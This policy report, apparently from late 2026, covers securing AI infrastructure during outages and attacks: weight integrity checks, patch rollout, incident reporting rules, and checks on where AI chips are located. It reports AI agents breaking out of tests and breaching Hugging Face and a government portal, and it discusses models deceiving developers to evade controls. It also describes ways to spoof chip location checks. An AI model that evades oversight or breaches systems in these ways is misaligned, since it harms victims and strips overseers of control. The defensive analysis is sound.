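The machine doing the check may itself be under attack. If it always has to return the same hash of the weights, an intruder can store that hash and return it each time. Mixing a fresh random number into each calculation prevents this, but the intruder can keep an untouched copy of the weights on disk and hash that instead. The check therefore has to run in software that the intruder does not control, and attestation can help show that it does.

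Developers can also send the server test questions and compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. This would reveal a different model, but probably not a small change that only affects how the model responds to one secret phrase. If developers have good reason to suspect a server, rebuilding it, replacing its keys and reloading the signed weights is usually better than trying to prove that nothing has changed.

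None of these checks shows that the model is safe, because a developer can sign a model that learned a hidden weakness in training, and its hashes will still match.

### When a fix causes the outage

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) says Google reported in November that hackers were using language models and agent frameworks to identify flaws from the patches that fix them. This is a strong reason to install patches within hours, as the NCSC advises, but the outages that month are a reason for caution.

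Besides the failures at Microsoft and the Federal Aviation Administration, a system outage delayed United Airlines flights on November 16, and a software bug at JPMorgan Chase held up customers' transactions. The next day, an internal update disrupted Apple's App Store and music service, Marriott's customers had trouble signing in, and an NSA network for classified messages went down. The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Someone did breach an unclassified CIA system, but no account connects this to the outages. At least four of the seven disruptions followed a deliberate change: Microsoft's server upgrade, the aviation agency's new router, Apple's update and the NSA's maintenance.

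The NSA case is the one most often blamed on hurried patching. In October the agency urged organisations to fix serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, after AI helped to find them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources who linked the outage to the patching. The NSA mentioned only "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". The network appeared to be working again by November 20, according to *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

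There is fairly good evidence that patching caused the outage, but much less evidence that haste did, since a patch can break an old system even if the staff take their time. The NSA's warning came out on October 21, nearly four weeks before its network failed, and the agency has not published a technical explanation.

Clayton said Americans should expect more outages as companies and agencies modernise, according to Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026). Soghoian fears that a rushed change of encryption could take down important systems. AI may not make the repairs much safer. Justin Cappos, a New York University professor who helped design TUF, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is not quite as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them.

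In May, US officials were debating whether to give agencies days instead of weeks to install patches. ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026) reports that experts think many patches need to be installed faster, but that a shorter deadline alone is unlikely to achieve this and could sometimes slow the work.

### Staged release, rollback and physical delivery

A staged release sends an update to a few machines first and to the rest only if those keep working. Suppose a developer has 1,000 servers and a patch with a 2% chance of disabling every server that installs it. Installing it everywhere at once would disable 20 servers on average. Trying it on ten servers first would reduce that average to 0.2, provided the fault shows up there.

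Meanwhile, the other 990 servers remain exposed. If attackers break into 0.1% of them an hour, each hour of delay leads to about one more breached server, so a delay of up to 20 hours is worthwhile. If a breached server does five times as much harm as a disabled one, the limit falls to about four hours. The right delay depends on how actively attackers are using the flaw, so a fixed delay for all patches will often be wrong.

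| Method | Time needed | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Hours to days | Limits a fault that appears quickly | Misses a fault that needs unusual conditions |
| Rollback | Minutes, if the old version is on site | Restores service after a bad update | Brings back the weakness that the update fixed |
| Physical media | Hours to days | Works without a network | Can carry malicious software into an isolated site |

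To meet the 24-hour limit for an urgent fix, a developer might update 1% of servers, wait two hours, update 10%, wait another four hours, then update the rest within 12 hours of starting. The developer should never update the main and backup monitoring systems in the same stage. An order to suspend a model should skip the stages and go everywhere at once, since the worst likely result of a mistake is that users wait. Staging would probably not have prevented Microsoft's outage, because the company had been rolling out the faulty fix since the summer and the defect appeared only when several conditions coincided.

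Rolling back to an older version is the obvious remedy for faults that appear late, but TUF blocks it because it looks like an attack. The developer can get around this by issuing new signed lists, with higher version numbers, that point to the old file. If the old filter had a known hole, staff should block the affected subjects until a better fix arrives. They should never roll back the cancellation of a stolen key, so the list of cancelled keys must be kept separate from the software.

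When the connection is down or suspected to be compromised, someone can carry the update on a drive. This may be faster for large files. Sending a terabyte of weights at 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours. Copying it to a drive at 200 megabytes a second takes about 83 minutes, and copying it off takes the same time, so a courier is faster if the journey takes less than about 19 hours.

The drive needs the same signed lists as an online update, and staff should check it on an isolated machine before connecting it to anything else. A timestamp file that is valid for one day may expire on the way, so the developer can issue one that lasts longer or send a fresh one over a satellite link, since the file is tiny. The site also needs a recent root file before the connection fails. Otherwise, its servers may reject a genuine fix because it was signed with new keys.

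## Get incident reports through when normal channels fail

When a data centre loses its connection, a courier can bring in a fix, but staff may also need to send out a warning. Developers of the most powerful AI models are legally required to report serious incidents, and the deadlines still apply during a network outage. Legislators specified what a report must contain but included almost nothing about how to send it when the usual channel fails.

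### Who must report what, and how fast

California's law, widely known as SB 53, covers developers who train a model using more than $10^{26}$ calculations. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires them to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
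- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm. This is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this kills or injures someone.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

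Only the last of these can apply before anyone has suffered harm.

New York uses the same definition with a much shorter deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it happened, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it did. The 72 hours can therefore start well before an investigation ends. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois will introduce a similar 72-hour rule at about the same time, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

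The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The July 2025 version of a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm.

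| Rule | Recipient | Usual deadline | Provision for an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), through a web portal | 15 days from discovery | None in the reporting section |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has to set up a reporting mechanism | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | None in the reporting section |
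| EU AI Act and code of practice | The AI Office, using the Commission's form | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the code | No specific one, though the code allows for exceptional circumstances |

In California and New York, the 24-hour warning about an imminent risk of death or serious injury can go to any appropriate authority, including a police force or public safety agency. Neither state's law specifies how it must be sent, so a phone call would presumably be enough. Ordinary reports are harder to send without the internet. Cal OES provides a link and a QR code for its portal but lists no phone number for incident reports.

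The US has no equivalent federal law. According to Fischer and Presta, no federal statute clearly requires companies to report that an AI agent has broken out of a test environment. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a bill on frontier AI oversight, the FRONTIER Act, which members of Congress introduced on July 23, 2026.

In October, the White House's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately. A few days later, Hoefer recounts, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for doing so. Until that process exists, developers have no settled place to send their reports.

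NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. It recommends notifying the government, coordinating with affected parties and sharing information publicly. It also advises companies to rehearse their reporting and to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents to them.

The agencies define a "control incident" much more broadly than California defines a critical incident. It occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight, even if nobody is harmed. The agencies also define a "near-miss" as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

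The agencies don't count an agent's misbehavior as a control incident if the primary cause was hidden instructions that an outsider slipped into its input. This exclusion could delay reports during an attack, because a developer may need days to find out whether an agent acted on such instructions. The developer should report what the agent did and classify the incident later.

### How the Hugging Face breach was reported

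The July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents tested these rules while every network was working. Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed the breach when OpenAI revealed its own role and notified the AI Office. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials believed the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

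Officials could understandably reach that view. The breach didn't kill or injure anyone, and no public account puts the damage near $1 billion. The agents did get around OpenAI's controls, but that would have required a report only if they had deceived OpenAI and shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the standard.

Lawyers disagree about the EU rule. Fischer and Presta doubt that it covered the breach, which caused no death, infrastructure disruption, violation of fundamental rights or serious property damage. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report this breach, although the rule may not cover future ones. The AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient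 and opened an investigation.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, uses the breach to argue that current rules fail at several points. A developer may not have to report a serious safety failure at all. If it does, nobody has to investigate independently, and other developers may never learn the lessons. GovAI points out that the public heard about the year's incidents from independent researchers, government testers, AI companies and victims.

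The brief recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, and rules on which data developers must keep. Developers would have to plan how to fix what failed, and someone would check that they fixed it.

These proposals have met little open resistance from the bodies they concern. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but in August asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). On September 18, the day GovAI's brief appeared, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations, published two months later, include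 wider incident reporting and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). None of this was a direct reply to GovAI, and the recommendations are not yet law.

The more serious objection is that companies may not report candidly. Hoefer observes that a frank report shows plaintiffs and prosecutors what a company knew and when, which gives the company a reason to write less. GovAI proposes testing "safe harbor" arrangements that would encourage early and candid reports. Wider reporting duties would also produce many more reports, which a regulator would have to read during the same wave of attacks that caused them.

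A wider duty to report would not fix poor delivery either. Fischer and Presta report that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, it waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI had a working internet connection throughout, but it apparently lacked a named person to contact and a habit of sending a short warning before its findings were complete.

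### When the regulator is the victim

Regulators can lose their own systems in an attack. On October 22, 2026, the European Commission detected the first signs of an AI-driven attack, which it confirmed publicly on November 19. The attackers reportedly used ARTEX, the free hacking tool in the FBI's November alert. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack disrupted personnel systems for more than ten days, affecting payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation.

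The Commission deliberately caused some of the disruption by taking several applications offline as a precaution. It had restored most of them by November 19, according to *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson said investigators had found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand. The investigation was still open at the time, and the attackers' identity and motive remain unknown.

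Neither Martin nor Cameron reports that the attack affected the AI Office's reporting channel. But a ten-day interruption of such a channel would last longer than New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and the two shortest deadlines in the EU code. Developers who missed a deadline because of the interruption would not be at fault, and the regulator might have closed the channel itself for good reasons.

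The four weeks of silence also matter, because they let developers keep sending reports to a system that nobody was reading. The Commission's spokesperson said that publicising defensive measures could make them less effective. That is a reasonable argument for keeping technical details private, but it is a weak argument for silence, because a regulator can announce that its portal is closed and give a phone number without revealing why.

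An attacker who gets into a reporting system could also read the reports, which describe how an agent escaped or which safeguard failed, sometimes before the developer has fixed the problem. Both states exempt these reports from public records laws and require precautions against unauthorised access, but neither measure helps once an intruder has a staff member's login. Regulators should therefore move reports off the public-facing portal soon after they arrive.

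### Too many reports

A reporting channel can also fail because too many people use it. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. The reports were about stolen or exposed personal data, not misbehaving AI systems, but they show how quickly the workload can grow.

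The surge comes to about 52 reports a day. Suppose an office can process 20 a day, an invented figure. After 16 days, its backlog would be

$$830 - (16 \times 20) = 510 \text{ reports}.$$

If the office handled reports in order of arrival, a warning received on the last day would wait about 25 days, even if no more reports arrived. That would be too late for a warning about an agent loose in a hospital's network.

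Sorting the reports by urgency solves much of the problem. At five minutes per report, one person can sort a day's 52 reports in a little over four hours. If one in 20 is urgent, the office has two or three urgent cases a day and can handle them all immediately, even as the rest of the backlog grows. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists this kind of triage among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

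State offices in California and New York must review incident reports from developers, but can choose whether to review those from the public. This is a sensible way to protect staff time, but it puts victims at a disadvantage. Hugging Face noticed its intruders before OpenAI did, yet it might have had to report them through the public queue because it was outside OpenAI. A regulator should give companies that appear to be victims of an AI agent the same priority as developers.

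### False reports written by AI

AI makes it cheap to bury a genuine report under false ones. A language model can write 1,000 varied, plausible incident reports, probably for a few dollars. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, or a full day's work for more than ten people. An attacker could send them just before an attack, or use them to discredit a particular developer.

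Reporting systems have received false submissions that nobody intended, such as Claude's murder tip to the Philadelphia police. There is much less public evidence of anyone deliberately flooding an AI incident portal.

Filters reduce the number of false reports staff have to read, but they sometimes reject genuine ones. Suppose 1,000 false reports and ten genuine ones arrive in a day, and a filter catches 98% of the false ones but wrongly rejects 5% of the genuine ones. Staff would have only about 30 reports to read, but they would miss a genuine one every two days on average. A filter should therefore move suspicious reports to the back of the queue instead of deleting them, and the automatic reply should include a phone number for emergencies.

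Digital signatures are a better defence for reports from developers. Few companies train models large enough for these laws to apply, so a regulator could record a public key for each company and put signed reports in a separate queue. New York could do this easily, because from 2027 large developers must file a disclosure statement there with three points of contact, and the office can presumably ask for a public key as well.

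The public queue still needs its own staff, because victims and whistleblowers usually won't have registered a key. A signed report can be false if an intruder has stolen the developer's key or is working from inside its systems. The most dangerous false message may be a retraction, since an intruder who finds a genuine warning in a developer's outbox can follow it with "false alarm, now resolved". Staff should confirm every retraction by calling a number they already have on file.

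### A fallback procedure

The procedure proposed below is for a developer and a regulator that expect to lose their usual connection at some point. Most of it costs very little, but they have to agree on it while the network still works.

1. **Exchange contacts and keys.** Each side gives the other three named people, with phone numbers that reach them at night, and a public key. Both sides print the list. New York's three contacts are a good start, but the duty runs in one direction, because the law does not require the office to name three people of its own. The two sides also exchange a sealed sheet of six-digit codes, each of which works once. AI can imitate a familiar voice well enough to fool a listener, whereas a stranger who guesses a code has a one in a million chance of being right.

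2. **Choose routes that can fail separately.** Many office phones run over the same internet connection as email, so a developer needs at least one mobile phone on another network and a satellite phone or messaging device. Someone has to keep these charged and know where on the site they can get a signal. If everything else fails, a person can drive to the regulator or the nearest police station.

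3. **Send a minimum first message.** California and New York both require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether internal use was involved. In an emergency the message also needs a code, a report number, whether the danger is continuing and what help the developer wants.

4. **Get a receipt from a person.** The regulator calls back on a listed number, reads out its own code, repeats the main facts and gives a reference number and the time. An automatic reply proves only that a machine stored the message. If nobody calls back within 15 minutes, the developer tries the next contact, and after an hour the next route.

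5. **File the fuller report later.** Both states allow developers to amend a report when they learn more, so nothing is lost by sending a short one early. The full version can follow when the connection returns, or on an encrypted drive if the deadline comes first.

A first message can be very short. In an invented case, a developer might read this over a satellite phone:

> Example AI, report 3, code 482915. On March 4 at 14:10 UTC we found that an agent had escaped an internal test and was changing settings on a hospital network. It is still active and patients could die. We need the hospital's emergency contact. Call us back on the second number on your list.

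This takes less than half a minute to read aloud and contains everything both states require in a report. It leaves out how the agent escaped, which the developer may not know yet and which an eavesdropper could use. In the call-back, the developer can also read out the hash of the relevant logs. Investigators can then check that nobody changed the logs between the first message and the full report.

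The developer should record the time, route and result of every failed attempt. Neither state's reporting section has an outage provision, so a late report may count as a violation even if the regulator's portal was down. In New York, a large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A record of 30 unanswered calls would be much better than an assurance that staff had tried, though it would not guarantee leniency.

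Earlier planning allowed 12 hours without a working report channel. That limit suits routine reports, which are due within days. When lives are at risk, the developer should start the fallback the first time the portal fails, because working out what happened may already have taken half of the 24 hours allowed for reporting.

Cal OES has a State Warning Center whose staff work around the clock to identify threats and alert all levels of government (California State Senate, 2023). No public source shows that the center accepts reports of AI incidents. If Cal OES gave the staff a one-page script for taking them and published the center's phone number beside the portal link, it would have a fallback within weeks, without a new law.

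### One portal or several recipients

A developer with customers in California, New York, Illinois and the EU may soon have to report the same incident to four authorities, each with its own form and deadline, and also follow whatever process the White House adopts. If each form takes two hours, the staff who understand the incident best could spend a full working day on them during a crisis. A single national portal would save most of that time, but its failure would cut off every authority at once.

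| Arrangement | During an outage | During a flood of reports | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central portal | Every report stops | One team sees the whole pattern but can be overwhelmed | An intruder can read everything in one place |
| Several separate recipients | Some reports still get through | Work is spread out, but several teams read the same reports | Each authority assumes another is acting |
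| One form, copied to several recipients | Some reports still get through | One authority leads and the others can take over | Every copy is another target for thieves |

Both state laws allow some centralisation by letting officials designate a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as their own. A developer can then comply with the state law by following the federal rule. New York also requires the developer to send its office a copy of the report at the same time as it reports to federal authorities. Counsel Stack's text of the California law contains no such requirement, so California might have to rely on the federal government to pass reports on. New York's version is safer because a copy sent directly to the state can still arrive if the federal system fails.

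The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from an association of AI developers, also favours several channels that reinforce one another. The benefit depends on the receiving agencies using separate cloud providers and login services.

The best recipient also depends on the type of report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and uses nine case studies from safety-critical industries to compare systems run by regulators with those run by other agencies. American pilots can report close calls to NASA, which has no power to punish them, while accidents go to the authorities that investigate them. A similar division would suit AI. Near misses could go to a body that can't punish developers, and these reports could wait until the network recovers,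 which would keep the emergency line free.

In an emergency, it seems best to send one standard form to two authorities on separate systems. They should agree beforehand which of them leads. The other should keep its copy and act only if the lead does not confirm within an hour. More than two recipients would add little protection and give more people access to descriptions of unfixed weaknesses.

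## Check where AI chips are when the network is unreliable

Developers write their own incident reports, so a regulator learns only what developers notice and choose to disclose. A body that enforces limits on AI chips needs evidence that doesn't depend on the owner's word, starting with evidence of where the chips are. If an owner has secretly moved 10,000 chips abroad, an inspector can't visit them or check what they compute.

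The most immediate use of location checks is against smuggling. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and smugglers often get around this by buying through shell companies in third countries. *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan, 2025) cites an estimate that about 100,000 restricted chips reached China in 2024, with a possible range of tens of thousands to a million. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, he acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

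### Measure distance by delay

The leading proposal relies on the time a signal takes to travel. A verifier sets up landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives a detailed design, and the core of it is a short exchange:

1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and sends the result back.
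3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature.

If the signal travels at speed $v$ and the round trip takes time $t$, the distance $d$ to the chip satisfies

$$d \le \frac{v \times t}{2}.$$

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China or on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. It could still be in Malaysia or Indonesia. The measured delay includes the time the chip spends signing, and each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the limit.

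Most AI chips can't run this exchange themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same server relays the messages. Each landmark repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time, because congestion can only add delay. Even if congestion slows 80% of the attempts, the chance that it slows all 20 is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%, provided the delays are independent. The chip must lie where the circles from several landmarks overlap.

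Precision depends mostly on how close the nearest landmark is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) placed one rented chip within 79 kilometres where landmarks were dense, and another within 298 kilometres where they were sparse. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but checking a data centre near a border requires more landmarks or a visit.

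A fast reply is much stronger evidence of a chip's location than a slow one, because an owner can always delay a reply. With a delay, a chip in Malaysia can look as if it might be anywhere. The check can confirm that a chip is in a permitted area, but it can't prove that it is in a forbidden one. Most alarms will mean only that the verifier failed to confirm a location.

### What has to be true for the check to work

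The chip's key must exist only in that chip. If a smuggler copies the key to a computer in Malaysia, that computer can answer for a chip in China, and the landmark will record a short delay and a valid signature.

The landmark must also report delays accurately and be where the verifier thinks it is. An intruder who controls it can report any delay, which could clear a smuggled chip or incriminate an honest owner. *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends a method that stays accurate when a fraction of the landmarks are bad. This protection is lost if an intruder breaks into a login service that all the landmarks share.

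The landmark's clock is less of a worry. The landmark times both the start and end of the exchange, so its clock doesn't need to agree with any other. If the clock ran 1% slow, a limit of 1,000 kilometres would shrink to 990.

A verifier can easily be wrong about the route a reply took. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chain of microwave towers could bring a 10-millisecond reply from 1,500 kilometres away. A cautious verifier should assume this speed rather than the lower speed of light in fibre. But internet traffic usually travels much more slowly than either, because cables take detours and equipment adds delays, so designers want tighter estimates than this speed gives. In the published design, landmarks measure the delays between one another and fit a curve that covers about 95% of the distances they observe.

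This calibration makes the estimate more precise but gives up the physical guarantee. Suppose ordinary traffic in a region covers 100 kilometres per millisecond. A calibrated system would then place a chip with a 10-millisecond round trip within 500 kilometres, although the chip could be 1,000 kilometres away if a smuggler had connected it through a direct private cable. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists such cables among the ways to evade the check. They would be expensive for a smuggler but not for a government. A verifier could use the physical limit to clear chips, and the calibrated estimate only to decide which ones to investigate first.

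When distance is calculated from the physical limit on signal speed, an unreliable network can make a chip seem farther away but never nearer. Outages and congestion therefore cause false alarms, while false reassurance comes from stolen keys and false servers.

### Attackers have broken similar hardware

James Petrie, a specialist in chip security at the Future of Life Institute, told Mulligan that NVIDIA's secret key is stored on the chip and is difficult to remove. Academic attacks on other processors are a reason not to rely completely on the key being hard to remove. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 in which someone with physical access attaches a device to a computer's memory and extracts secrets that the processor is supposed to protect. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the root secret behind attestation from one generation of AMD server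 processors using software alone.

These attacks show that hardware designed to keep a chip's keys secret sometimes fails. However, they targeted general-purpose processors, so they don't show that anyone can copy an NVIDIA AI chip's key.

The physical attacks matter more for smuggling than for ordinary cloud computing. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of the technology, explains that the security model assumes whoever hosts the machine will not attack the hardware. This is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company with guards and cameras, but a smuggler owns the machine and can work on it for months in private.

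Each chip has its own key, so someone with 1,000 smuggled chips might have to carry out a physical attack 1,000 times. A software flaw would make the job much easier. A verifier can look for signs of copying, such as the same key being used in two places. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* suggests identifying a chip by physical quirks instead of a key, but says this gives weaker guarantees.

### Most alarms during an outage are false

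Suppose a verifier tracks a million chips, of which smugglers have taken 1,000. The smuggled chips never answer. An outage then silences 2% of the other 999,000, which is 19,980 chips. The share of silent chips that are really smuggled is

$$\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000 + 19{,}980} \approx 4.8\%.$$

The check has caught every smuggled chip, yet about 19 out of 20 alarms are false. An agency that sent an inspector after each one would waste nearly all its visits. The result depends heavily on how many legitimate chips have lost contact:

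| Legitimate chips silent | False alarms | All alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 1,999 | 50% |
| 2% | 19,980 | 20,980 | 5% |
| 10% | 99,900 | 100,900 | 1% |

Waiting greatly reduces false alarms. If 99% of the chips that the outage cut off are responding again after three days, only about 200 false alarms remain and 83% of the alarms are real. *Location Verification for AI Chips* similarly recommends repeating the measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious pattern persists.

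The verifier can also group the alarms by site. The 19,980 silent chips might belong to 20 data centres with about 1,000 chips each, so 20 phone calls and a telecoms company's fault report could explain most of them. But a smuggler can use an outage as cover, or cause one, so a site with a good explanation still has to show afterwards that it has its chips. The verifier should first investigate chips that stopped answering weeks before the outage.

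It is harder to tell what has happened to a chip that has never answered. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the check works only after someone has installed and connected a chip, and smugglers often divert chips in transit. Without further rules, the verifier can't distinguish a smuggled chip from one waiting in a warehouse. The verifier therefore needs a register of exported chips and a deadline for each chip's first answer.

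These calculations assume that smuggled chips don't respond to location checks. If the smugglers have copied the chips' keys and set up impostors in permitted countries, the 1,000 smuggled chips cause no alarms, and every alarm in the table is false.

### From a demonstration to NVIDIA's own tool

Researchers have shown that the basic method works on NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used servers rented from Google's cloud. A verifier may therefore not need to build its own landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary". It shows that the chip can answer a timed challenge, but not how well the system would work with a million chips or with owners trying to deceive it.

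The cost looks modest. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank where Grunewald works, estimates that a worldwide network would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Updating the chips' firmware would cost under $1 million. These figures leave out the cost of inspectors to follow up on alarms.

NVIDIA has built a similar check into Fleet Intelligence, a service that was voluntary when the company announced it in December 2025. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Voltgrid News says NVIDIA has not said when the requirement will take effect. The service covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia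 Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

Under this change, some of the companies most exposed to smuggling will no longer be free to opt out. Other kinds of buyers still can, and a shell company that plans to ship its chips to China has no reason to install the software. NVIDIA would notice only if it compared the chips it had sold with those that report in.

NVIDIA also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from chips that later reach smugglers. In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen recommend that a third party certified by the US government run the landmarks. They consider timed checks backed by physical inspections the most practical approach, and expect them to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs. But they warn that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

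### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised version in March 2026. That version, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department one year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The original bill allowed 180 days.

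The department could choose the mechanism. The US House of Representatives' July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act* lists on-site audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, timed checks from a landmark server, and other methods that the department finds reliable. It also says that the Act doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, goes too far in saying that the bill forbids kill switches, because the passage it quotes says only that the bill doesn't require them.

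The March version also changed the reporting rule in a way that matters during an outage. Under the July 2025 draft, an exporter had to report "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Under the March version, someone has to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces export controls, whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Read literally, this rule would require almost 21,000 reports in the example above. The bill softens it by directing the department to allow "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism, but doesn't specify how long that is.

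The bill is close to passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed. Negotiators had not released the final text by the next day, so the details could still change. If the bill becomes law this month with the March deadline, the requirement would have to be in place by December 2027.

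### Whether the industry could do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade groups had earlier asked for a full feasibility review before any legislation. They also worry that foreign customers who distrust an American tracking system might buy from Huawei instead.

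NVIDIA may hold a different view in private. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that when the company's representatives discussed whether they could implement it, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they "never put anything in writing". NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

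Foster supports the bill, and nobody else has confirmed the conversations he describes, but his account fits the public evidence. NVIDIA had already acknowledged that a system that reports a chip's location was technically feasible, and it has since built one. It is therefore hard to argue that such a system is infeasible, at least in a basic form. A fairer criticism is that it is untested, since no public trial has measured false alarms across a large fleet or paid experts to try to cheat the system.

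Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a different objection, that a chip's location doesn't show how it is being used. Better engineering would not fix this. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, so a verifier also needs evidence of what the chip computes. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips.

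### Audits, grace periods and extra servers

A verifier who expects outages needs a second way to confirm where chips are. The options differ most in whether they still work without an internet connection.

| Measure | Use without an internet connection | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
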